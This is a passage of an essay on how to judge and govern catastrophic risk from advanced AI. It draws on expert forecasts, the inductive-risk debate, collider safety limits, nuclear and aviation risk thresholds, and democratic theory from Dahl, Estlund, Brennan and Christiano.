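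These revisions show that the forecasters now think their earlier dates were too late, but not that the new dates are right. The groups and the panel also defined their milestones differently, so the gap of about 20 years between their forecasts is only approximate, though it is large enough that events should show quite soon which is closer. The AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too early if AI cannot replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. If AI can do that by then, 2050 will look far too late.

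### A record that stops short of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run disasters, so a good record on AI test scores gives little guidance about whom to trust on extinction. One reason may be that people who disagree about extinction often agree about the next few years. According to a finding quoted by a reader of the Institute's announcement, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. If a worried expert and a sceptical superforecaster both give a 30% chance that an event will happen by 2025, their forecasts will be equally accurate whatever happens.

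People with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. AI experts as a whole put it at 3%. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. But Hadshar says superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which may be because they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

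Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, both groups will have made another large error, and the superforecasters' will be larger. That would test only their forecasts of when such AI arrives, not of whether it causes a catastrophe.

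## Can science say how much risk is acceptable?

Even if forecasters agreed on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, someone would still have to decide whether that chance was low enough. Scientists who call something "safe" are also making a value judgment, because how much evidence they need before using the word depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid this risk. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that we should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt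 buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

Suppose the chance that a product is dangerous is *p*. Approving a dangerous product does harm *A*, and rejecting a safe one does harm *R*. Approval does less harm on average if

*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *R*, or *p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If selling a bad batch of buckles is four times as bad as scrapping a good one, the maker should sell when the chance of a defect is below 20%. If releasing a poisonous drug is 9,999 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the maker should release the drug only when the chance that it is poisonous is below 1 in 10,000. Laboratory tests can help estimate these chances, but they can't show how bad each mistake would be.

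### Can scientists report only the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each make a suitable decision, whereas a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" may be wrong for one of them.

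Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a 2% chance of live virus has accepted the claim that the chance is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept claims about probabilities either, but admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. It also didn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

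Value judgments can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks making dioxin look too dangerous, which could lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks making dioxin look too safe. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

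Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid such judgments by stating their uncertainty and wording their findings carefully. They could report a range of cancer rates, for example, instead of classifying every doubtful slide. But *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) points out that scientists still have to choose which models to include and how cautious to be. A wider range is less likely to be wrong, but it is also less useful to whoever has to decide. Philosophers still disagree. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, while Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey's reply.

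Douglas is probably right that estimates can't be entirely free of values, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful. How a pathologist classifies doubtful slides may change the estimated cancer rate, but it doesn't determine how many cancers a government should tolerate. Scientists can disclose the choices behind an estimate without setting the limit. Hicks and colleagues note that when scientists do have to make value judgments, they need not rely on their personal values. They could use the priorities of elected officials, or a regulator's legal duty to protect health.

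### A collider and 120 expected deaths

Around 2000, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States were preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new particle collider. Some people feared this would destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a "strangelet", a small lump of hypothetical matter. If it were stable and negatively charged, it might fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the planet.

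Physicists had theoretical arguments that such strangelets could not exist or form in the collider, and most specialists found them convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing high-energy collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If strangelets were destroying stars, astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. The groups used these facts to calculate upper limits on the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years of operation.

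Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that these limits were not low enough to show that the experiment was safe. There were then about 6 billion people, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to

6,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

| Basis for the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
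|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Observed exploding stars, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the expected number of deaths from the collider. The true risk could have been zero, and Kent thought there were good reasons to believe it was zero or very small. But someone who relies on an upper limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. Kent thought it clear that no government would license an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths below about ten.

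Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. Kent replied that standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. Anyone who rejects that principle needs another way to decide how small a chance of destroying the world is acceptable.

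The physicists had also misunderstood what some of their limits meant. In its first report, one group wrote that limits as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although that chance amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. The other group claimed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that group's own limit, the collider would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

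After Kent's criticism, the first group removed its reassuring comments, relied on the theoretical arguments instead, and said it was not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had relied partly on the original report in approving the experiment, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again.

Kent complained more broadly that physicists and administrators had decided how much risk was acceptable without consulting representatives of the public or specialists in risk management. The physicists' expertise in particle collisions did not make them experts on risk analysis.

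Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories had considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent was not persuaded, since the fact that everyone eventually dies would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

Kent instead started from British rules on radioactive waste, which he took to forbid more than a 1 in a million chance a year of killing about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a global catastrophe gives

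5 × (1/1,000,000) ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

He also roughly estimated that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to about 1 in 10²² a year, which is 10 trillion times stricter than the asteroid test. People could agree on all the physics and still disagree about which of these limits to use.

It's hard to see how anyone could show that a risk was as low as 1 in 10¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in the supporting argument would usually be much higher. Kent also conceded that these limits leave out the experiment's benefits. But the collider's defenders had called the risk negligible, and benefits couldn't make it so, though they could make it worth taking.

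Rudner had similarly asked how sure the atomic bomb scientists had been that the bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Kent reports that in 1959 a magazine published an answer from Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, who said he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed almost 7,000 expected deaths. But the physicist Hans Bethe, who had studied the danger, thought Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too high.

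### How regulators choose a number

In some industries, regulators set numerical limits on risk before anyone asks for approval. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples, including the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

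Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two limits for the chance that a nuclear plant will kill a member of the public:

- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is unacceptable.
- Below 1 in a million a year, it is "broadly acceptable".

Between the two limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This generally means reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The approach comes from a 1974 British law on health and safety at work. Critics say it is vague and can discourage innovation.

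Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose their limits in three main ways. One is to look at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Another is to copy the limits in other industries, as most regulators seem to have done. This may be why so many of them use 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual. The third is to weigh costs against benefits systematically, which few have tried. Maritime regulators did this by estimating aviation's benefit per death, with airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships.

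American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, and consulted the public. They also set the limit on deaths from reactor accidents at 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). If those other risks killed 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. Experts could measure the other risks, but somebody had to choose the 0.1%.

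Regulators disagree more about accidents that kill many people at once. Their limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. British limits for transporting dangerous substances are much looser than Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations. The difference could reflect the benefits of each activity, the cost of making it safer or how cautious each regulator is.

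### Risk limits for AI

AI companies have mostly used a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. It specifies an ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that would lead the company to add safeguards or delay a model's release. Koessler and colleagues point out that testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company is accepting. Some models that cross it may be harmless because criminals can't get access to them, and others may be dangerous in ways nobody tested.

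They suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work backwards from that limit. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a deadly biological attack. It would work out the steps from a user's first question to an attack, estimate how much the model helps with each one, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the total risk reaches 1 in 10,000. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after it has built the model.

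Companies have been slow to choose such limits. In 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that most thresholds were still defined qualitatively or by capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it had promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it.

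Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose different baselines. If each company counts its competitors' models as part of the baseline, every new model may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might then behave recklessly, partly because they expect their competitors to.

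Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set the limits and that developers prove they can stay below them. Their illustrative limits are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a widespread loss of control over AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 5,000 times the limit for loss of control. The comparison is rough because the suggested limits have no time period and would apply to individual developers.

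The British nuclear limits allow a clearer comparison, because human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. The table spreads some of the earlier forecasts evenly over the years they cover.

| Forecast | Total chance | Average chance a year | Position against the British nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | Unacceptable |
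| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 21,000 | Between the limits |
| US graduates, extinction by 2100, asked for a percentage | 2% | 1 in 3,900 | Unacceptable |
| US graduates, extinction by 2100, asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 2.3 billion | Broadly acceptable |

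This comparison favors AI, because the British limits cover the risk to one person, and regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many. Even on the strictest reading of the superforecasters' estimates, the risk would therefore be far above the limits regulators use for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

The last two rows support the main objection to risk limits for AI, that the estimates are too unreliable. The same population's estimates fell on opposite sides of both limits depending on how researchers worded the question. Individual experts disagree enormously, as Field noted. There have been few accidents to learn from, and nobody understands well how AI systems work or why they fail. Koessler and colleagues warn that strict limits would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Even in nuclear power, where engineers know much more about how the machines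 work, cores melted several times more often than the main early study predicted.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions about AI but not determine them until risk estimates improve. They add that the difficulty of choosing a limit is a poor reason to avoid it, since a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it has not specified one.

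Deciding what to do when nobody can estimate a risk well is itself a question of inductive risk. Unreliable estimates will delay a model if its developer must prove that it is safe, but will let it through if a regulator must prove that it is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues prefer to put the burden on the developer. However, their limit of 1 in 100,000 could be impossible to verify from experience, because a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure in each was that low. Developers would need other evidence, such as a reliable way to tell from a model's internal workings whether it is deceiving people. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on this was not yet good enough to strengthen a safety case much, so the limit could amount to a ban until such evidence exists.

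### The cost of delay

A ban would also have drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a chance *x* of failure, building it raises average life expectancy if

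(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

The 97% is the risk at which average life expectancy is the same either way, but that doesn't mean people should accept such a risk. At a 96% risk, the average would rise from 40 years to 56, but everyone would almost certainly die immediately. Someone who values the next 40 years more than the centuries after them could reasonably refuse.

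Nick Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In most of them, the best delay is no more than a few years, but it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. Giving less weight to distant years usually makes waiting more attractive. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

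The deaths from a delay can be compared directly with the deaths it might prevent. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die in a year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would cost 62 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

62 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

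That calculation counts only people alive today, as Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by just 1 in 1.6 billion. Whether to count people who may never exist therefore matters far more than whether the risk is 1% or 10%. In the post introducing the paper, Bostrom emphasised that it leaves out other important factors that would affect the best date overall.

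Other value judgments can reverse the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must decide whether to build AI that makes people much richer but might kill them. In a version where the danger grows as AI produces more, the planner would almost never build it if extra wealth quickly loses value as people get richer. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström called the case for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

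People who care only about their own survival could disagree too. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with five years left would live longer on average by going ahead if the risk of immediate death was below 80%. For a child with 70 years left, the risk would have to be below 22%. If both believed the risk was 50%, going ahead would raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy but lower the child's.

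## Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

An 80-year-old and a child can agree about how dangerous superhuman AI is and still have good reasons to want opposite decisions about building it. Only one decision can apply to both, so somebody needs the right to make it. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, divides the right to rule into a moral power to create duties by giving orders and a moral permission to enforce them. A company that builds a dangerous AI needs a similar justification if it exposes everyone to a risk they can't escape, because it has made a choice on their behalf, even though it gives no orders.

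### Plato's guardians

Plato argued in *The Republic* that philosophers should rule because they know what is good for everyone. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) called this idea guardianship and tested it on nuclear policy. Dahl thought the case for guardians was probably as strong there as anywhere, because few subjects are as complex and none has larger consequences. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge, and the will to pursue the public good instead of their own. Someone could make the same case for AI developers, who know their models better than anyone else.

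Dahl replied that the central questions about nuclear weapons are moral, such as whether a country may threaten a war it would be wrong to fight, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Training in weapons doesn't help anyone answer these questions, and may even dull a person's moral sense.

He also described a choice between two strategies. Under the first, war is unlikely but would kill almost every American. Under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. If the chances of war are 10% and 40%, and there are 240 million Americans, roughly the population at the time, both strategies give 24 million expected deaths. An expert can estimate the chances of war, but nothing in nuclear physics or military planning shows which strategy to prefer.

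Dahl doubted the experts' technical judgment too. American planners put several separately targeted warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single-warhead missiles. The critics had relied on common sense about how rivals behave, which was outside the planners' specialty.

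Dahl's last objection was that true guardians would hold power permanently, unlike a general, whose power the public delegates and can take back. Only a revolution could remove the guardians. Dahl thought they would become corrupt and hear only what their subordinates wanted them to hear. Nobody had found a reliable way to choose guardians or dismiss bad ones.

Dahl knew that democracies also make terrible decisions, but he thought a flawed dictatorship was far worse than a flawed democracy. His argument allows for expert agencies that an elected government can overrule. AI companies are not guardians in his sense as long as governments can still regulate them. But if a company's AI killed everyone, or gave its owners power that no government could resist, the public could not reverse the decision.

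### What makes an expert the boss?

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. His reply to someone who claims power because they know more is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls their mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor, for example, usually knows best which operation a patient needs, but gets the right to perform it mainly from the patient's consent.

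Estlund gave another example in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate at Cato Unbound. Even if Catholics are right about what the law should be, most people would deny that this entitles Catholics to rule everyone else. Replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if every reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. This gives a veto to reasonable people who are mistaken, but not to people who want to dominate others.

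In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also thought that requiring general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy was right.

Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people, within limits, if the democratic process does better than chance and is the most accurate one that all reasonable points of view could accept. He doesn't think a large majority or a fair process is enough. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, since nobody could influence the result, but nobody wants to make laws that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner he privately thinks is innocent, because trials tend to reach the right verdict even though they sometimes fail. Estlund leaves open exactly which points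 of view are reasonable, and Caplan's charge of circularity is strongest on that point.

Suppose an AI company's staff are right that their next system will be safe. Outsiders can still reasonably doubt it, because the staff have money at stake and other experts disagree. Being right would not entitle the company to decide for those outsiders. Likewise, if safety researchers were right that the system was dangerous, that would not entitle them to impose a ban on their own authority.

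### A right to competent voters

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a mild form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. He would let only people with enough political knowledge vote, perhaps tested by an exam. His argument starts from the fact that a vote gives a person power over others as well as themselves.

Brennan also imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man for being a Muslim. It would be wrong to enforce their verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have momentous decisions forced on them by incompetent or morally unreasonable decision-makers. He argues that voters should have to meet the same standard if an election can lead to war or a depression.

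Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from having power, not that knowledge entitles anyone to it.

The difficulty is using an exam to decide who can vote. Estlund worries that people who pass might share some hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Brennan adds that an exam could exclude a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows the advice of a well-informed sister. He accepts that reasonable people could object to any such exam, but thinks excluding some voters would still be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

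An exam on AI would be especially hard to write. Safety researchers might consider the idea of instrumental convergence essential, but most of the AI experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with it, so an exam that required it could exclude many of them.

Brennan's argument doesn't help AI companies much either. Even if most voters were unfit to decide, it wouldn't follow that a company's board is fit to. His principle covers decisions backed by force, and a product launch isn't one, but one of his reasons for the principle is that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk. He compares an incompetent jury to a doctor who chooses a drug by reading letters in a bowl of soup. The same criticism would apply to a board that released a dangerous model without seriously assessing it.

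### Citizens choose the aims

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Christiano gives knowledge a more limited role. He starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and that everyone's own experience biases their view. He concludes that a government should treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. Giving extra votes to the competent would fail this test. People disagree about what competence is, so those with fewer votes would have good reason to think their interests counted for less.

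Christiano combines equality with expertise by dividing the work. Citizens choose what society should aim for and how to trade one aim against another, while politicians and experts work out how to achieve those aims. With AI, citizens might make the value judgment of how large a chance of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress. Experts would then estimate whether a particular system stayed within that limit.

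Voters still have to choose between politicians who propose different means. The blog post *Values Only Voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) says Christiano admits that voters don't know enough to choose between a candidate who favours free trade and one who favours protection. Two candidates could also both promise safe AI, one by licensing developers and the other by relying on the companies. A voter who wanted safety would need to know which approach would work.

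Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims. Criticism from the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need good reason to believe that experts are doing so. He argues that citizens can get it without becoming experts themselves, because rival parties and specialists have reasons to expose one another's bad science, and voters need only notice when that happens.

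That works best when specialists mostly agree, so alarms are rare. Well-known AI researchers disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that some of them are always raising an alarm. Citizens may also find it hard to set a numerical limit, because their answers about very small risks can depend on how the question is worded.

As a possible compromise, the philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends giving some power to expert institutions if their directives leave citizens several workable options. For example, an expert body might present a ban, a pause and a licensing system, with estimates of the risks and drawbacks of each, instead of recommending one. It would still have considerable power over which options to include.

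### Are large groups more accurate?

Another defence of democracy is that large groups make good decisions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, the theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes for what they believe is right, and judges independently of the others. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

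For 101 voters who are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances of exactly 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes:

P = Σ [101! / (*k*! (101 − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 51 to 101.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

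Condorcet's theorem applies to experts too. A majority of 15 independent experts who are each right 70% of the time is right 95% of the time. A tiny electorate of about 270 independent voters, each right 55% of the time, would match them. If real voters met the theorem's conditions, even excellent experts would struggle to beat them.

Voters usually don't judge independently. They persuade one another, get their information from the same places, and often share a political bias. Suppose all 101 voters rely on the same news reports. The reports are sound on three questions out of four, and each voter then has a 65% chance of being right. When the reports are misleading, that chance falls to 25%. The average voter is still right 55% of the time. But the majority is nearly always right when the reports are sound and nearly always wrong when they aren't, so it is right about 75% of the time,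 instead of the 84% expected if the voters judged independently. Increasing the number of voters to a million would still leave it at 75%.

Hélène Landemore's defense of the wisdom of groups relies on differences in how people think, rather than on errors cancelling out. She uses a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of problem-solvers typically does better than a group of the best individuals from the same pool. The best may all think alike and get stuck in the same place, where someone in a mixed group might see a way forward. Critics dispute both the theorem and Landemore's use of it. One limitation is that the theorem assumes the problem-solvers all agree about which solutions are better, whereas people deciding about AI often disagree because some care most about curing diseases and others about avoiding extinction.

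Diversity is still useful for finding mistakes. The Cumbrian farmers knew something the scientists didn't, that fencing in the sheep would ruin an experiment. A panel of only machine-learning engineers might miss how a hospital or an army would actually use a model. This is a good reason to consult many kinds of people, but it isn't evidence that an election would estimate the risk of extinction well. Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, and the question of whether a 1% risk is worth taking may not have one.

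### Consent to risk

Some philosophers judge a risk by whether the people exposed to it agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any chance did, nobody could drive without permission from every pedestrian they might hit.

Sven Ove Hansson suggested in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. On his account, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from a society with cars, ambulances and deliveries.

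Superhuman AI would have trouble passing Hansson's test, because a gamble that raised an 80-year-old's life expectancy could lower a child's. The system would then not work to the child's advantage. A low enough risk might pass, if people in poor countries also shared in the benefits. But someone still has to judge whether the system is fair and how large the risk is, so the test doesn't remove the need for a decision-maker.

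James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock reached a similar compromise between vetoes and majorities in *The Calculus of Consent*. Requiring unanimity protects each person from harm that others might impose, but makes agreement extremely slow and expensive. They argued that a sensible person would choose the rule that minimizes the total of this harm and the effort of reaching agreement, which they thought would be close to majority rule for ordinary decisions. Since superhuman AI could kill everyone, their reasoning seems to favour requiring much wider agreement than a bare majority.

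People do not consent to the risks of AI just by using it, even if they pay for it and their money helps fund the next models. Estlund rejects a similar argument by John Locke, that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Consent is meant to let people choose, and they can't choose something without realising they are doing so. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not knowingly agreed to a risk of extinction from its successors.

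Users also can't consent for people who have never used AI, and a user who gave it up would be no safer from a catastrophe. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) puts consumers at the bottom of a four-level scale of public influence, because their say is usually limited to optional surveys and feedback forms. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that about six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent".

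### The freedom to build

Developers can reply that they don't need consent, because people in a free society may build whatever the law allows. This is a good argument. If every inventor needed the public's approval, a nervous majority or an established competitor could block useful products, and nobody could plan a business because they wouldn't know the rules in advance.

But even Nozick's theory allows a community to ban activities that might seriously harm others, provided it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. Nozick also considered letting people take risks and compensate their victims afterwards. Compensation can work for a broken window, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

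The law may also allow something only because legislators have not considered it. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that the public should first decide whether it wants AI that can match a typical person at any cognitive task. They say that a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life such a system would change. Asking the public for suggestions would not solve this, because the company would still choose the questions and decide which answers to use.

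The argument from freedom is much stronger for a program that plans holidays than for a system that might kill people who never bought it. Obeying the current law protects developers from punishment, but it doesn't give them a right to have the law stay the same.

### Foreigners and future people

Even a perfectly democratic country would include only some of the people at risk; the United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's population. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* applies this principle to nuclear weapons and concludes that no single state can govern them democratically, because their use would affect people far beyond its borders. Superhuman AI raises the same problem, since one country's decisions about it would also affect people elsewhere.

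The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply consistently. A change in American interest rates affects borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should vote on it. The principle is more plausible if it covers only severe and irreversible harms, which would include extinction but not a rise in interest rates. Even then, no world electorate exists that could vote, and many governments don't represent their own people.

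These difficulties don't favour leaving the choice to companies. A board of ten people can't speak for the world any more than 340 million Americans can. An elected government at least represents some of the people affected. Its approval could be necessary but not enough, and foreign governments would still have grounds to object. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) notes that some prominent researchers go further and consider it wrong to develop superintelligence without explicit consent from humanity as a whole.

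People who haven't been born can't consent. Requiring their agreement would forbid every decision with lasting effects, including a decision not to build AI, since that could deprive them of its benefits. Someone alive now has to act for them. Rost describes a theory of government based on the duties of a trustee, who must act in the interests of others even if they didn't choose the trustee. Under this theory, the arrangement must also be revocable. Future people can reverse only some of the decisions made before their birth. A ban on superhuman AI can end after 20 years, but extinction is permanent. This favours caution, though a long ban would also do permanent harm to those who died waiting for a cure.

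### A rival who will build it anyway

Developers also argue that refusing to build superhuman AI would achieve nothing, because a less careful company or country would build it instead. If so, a careful developer could make everyone safer by building it first.

Whether a careful developer is right to go ahead because a rival might continue anyway depends partly on the probabilities. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful developer stops and the rival is certain to continue, the risk rises from 6% to 10%. But if there is only a 50% chance that the rival continues, stopping lowers the risk to 5%. Going ahead is safer only if that chance is above 60%.

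Even that assumes the careful developer's success would stop the rival from building anything. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.94 × 0.90, or about 15%. The rival may also be continuing only because it expects the careful developer to continue.

Lazar and Pascal deny that superhuman AI is inevitable and point out that countries have restricted human cloning. The comparison is encouraging but not very strong, because cloning people offers much less money and military power than advanced AI might, so a government could reasonably conclude that a rival would build it.

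That conclusion would be a reason for the government to let the careful developer continue, but not for the developer to decide alone, since every competitor can claim to be the careful one.

### If experts are better calibrated

Suppose a panel of experts had a long record of perfectly calibrated forecasts about technological disasters, and put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Voters would have a strong reason to believe the panel. If they ignored the forecast, they would be like Brennan's jury that ignored the evidence. Neither Condorcet's theorem nor Landemore's would be a good reason to settle the size of the risk by voting.

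The panel would still have no special right to decide whether a 3% risk was acceptable. It would not have the consent of the people it exposed to the risk, and its accuracy would not make its members representatives of people in other countries. Dahl's worry about power that nobody can take back would remain. According to Rost, Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* also rejects the claim that knowledge justifies political authority, without doubting that experts know more.

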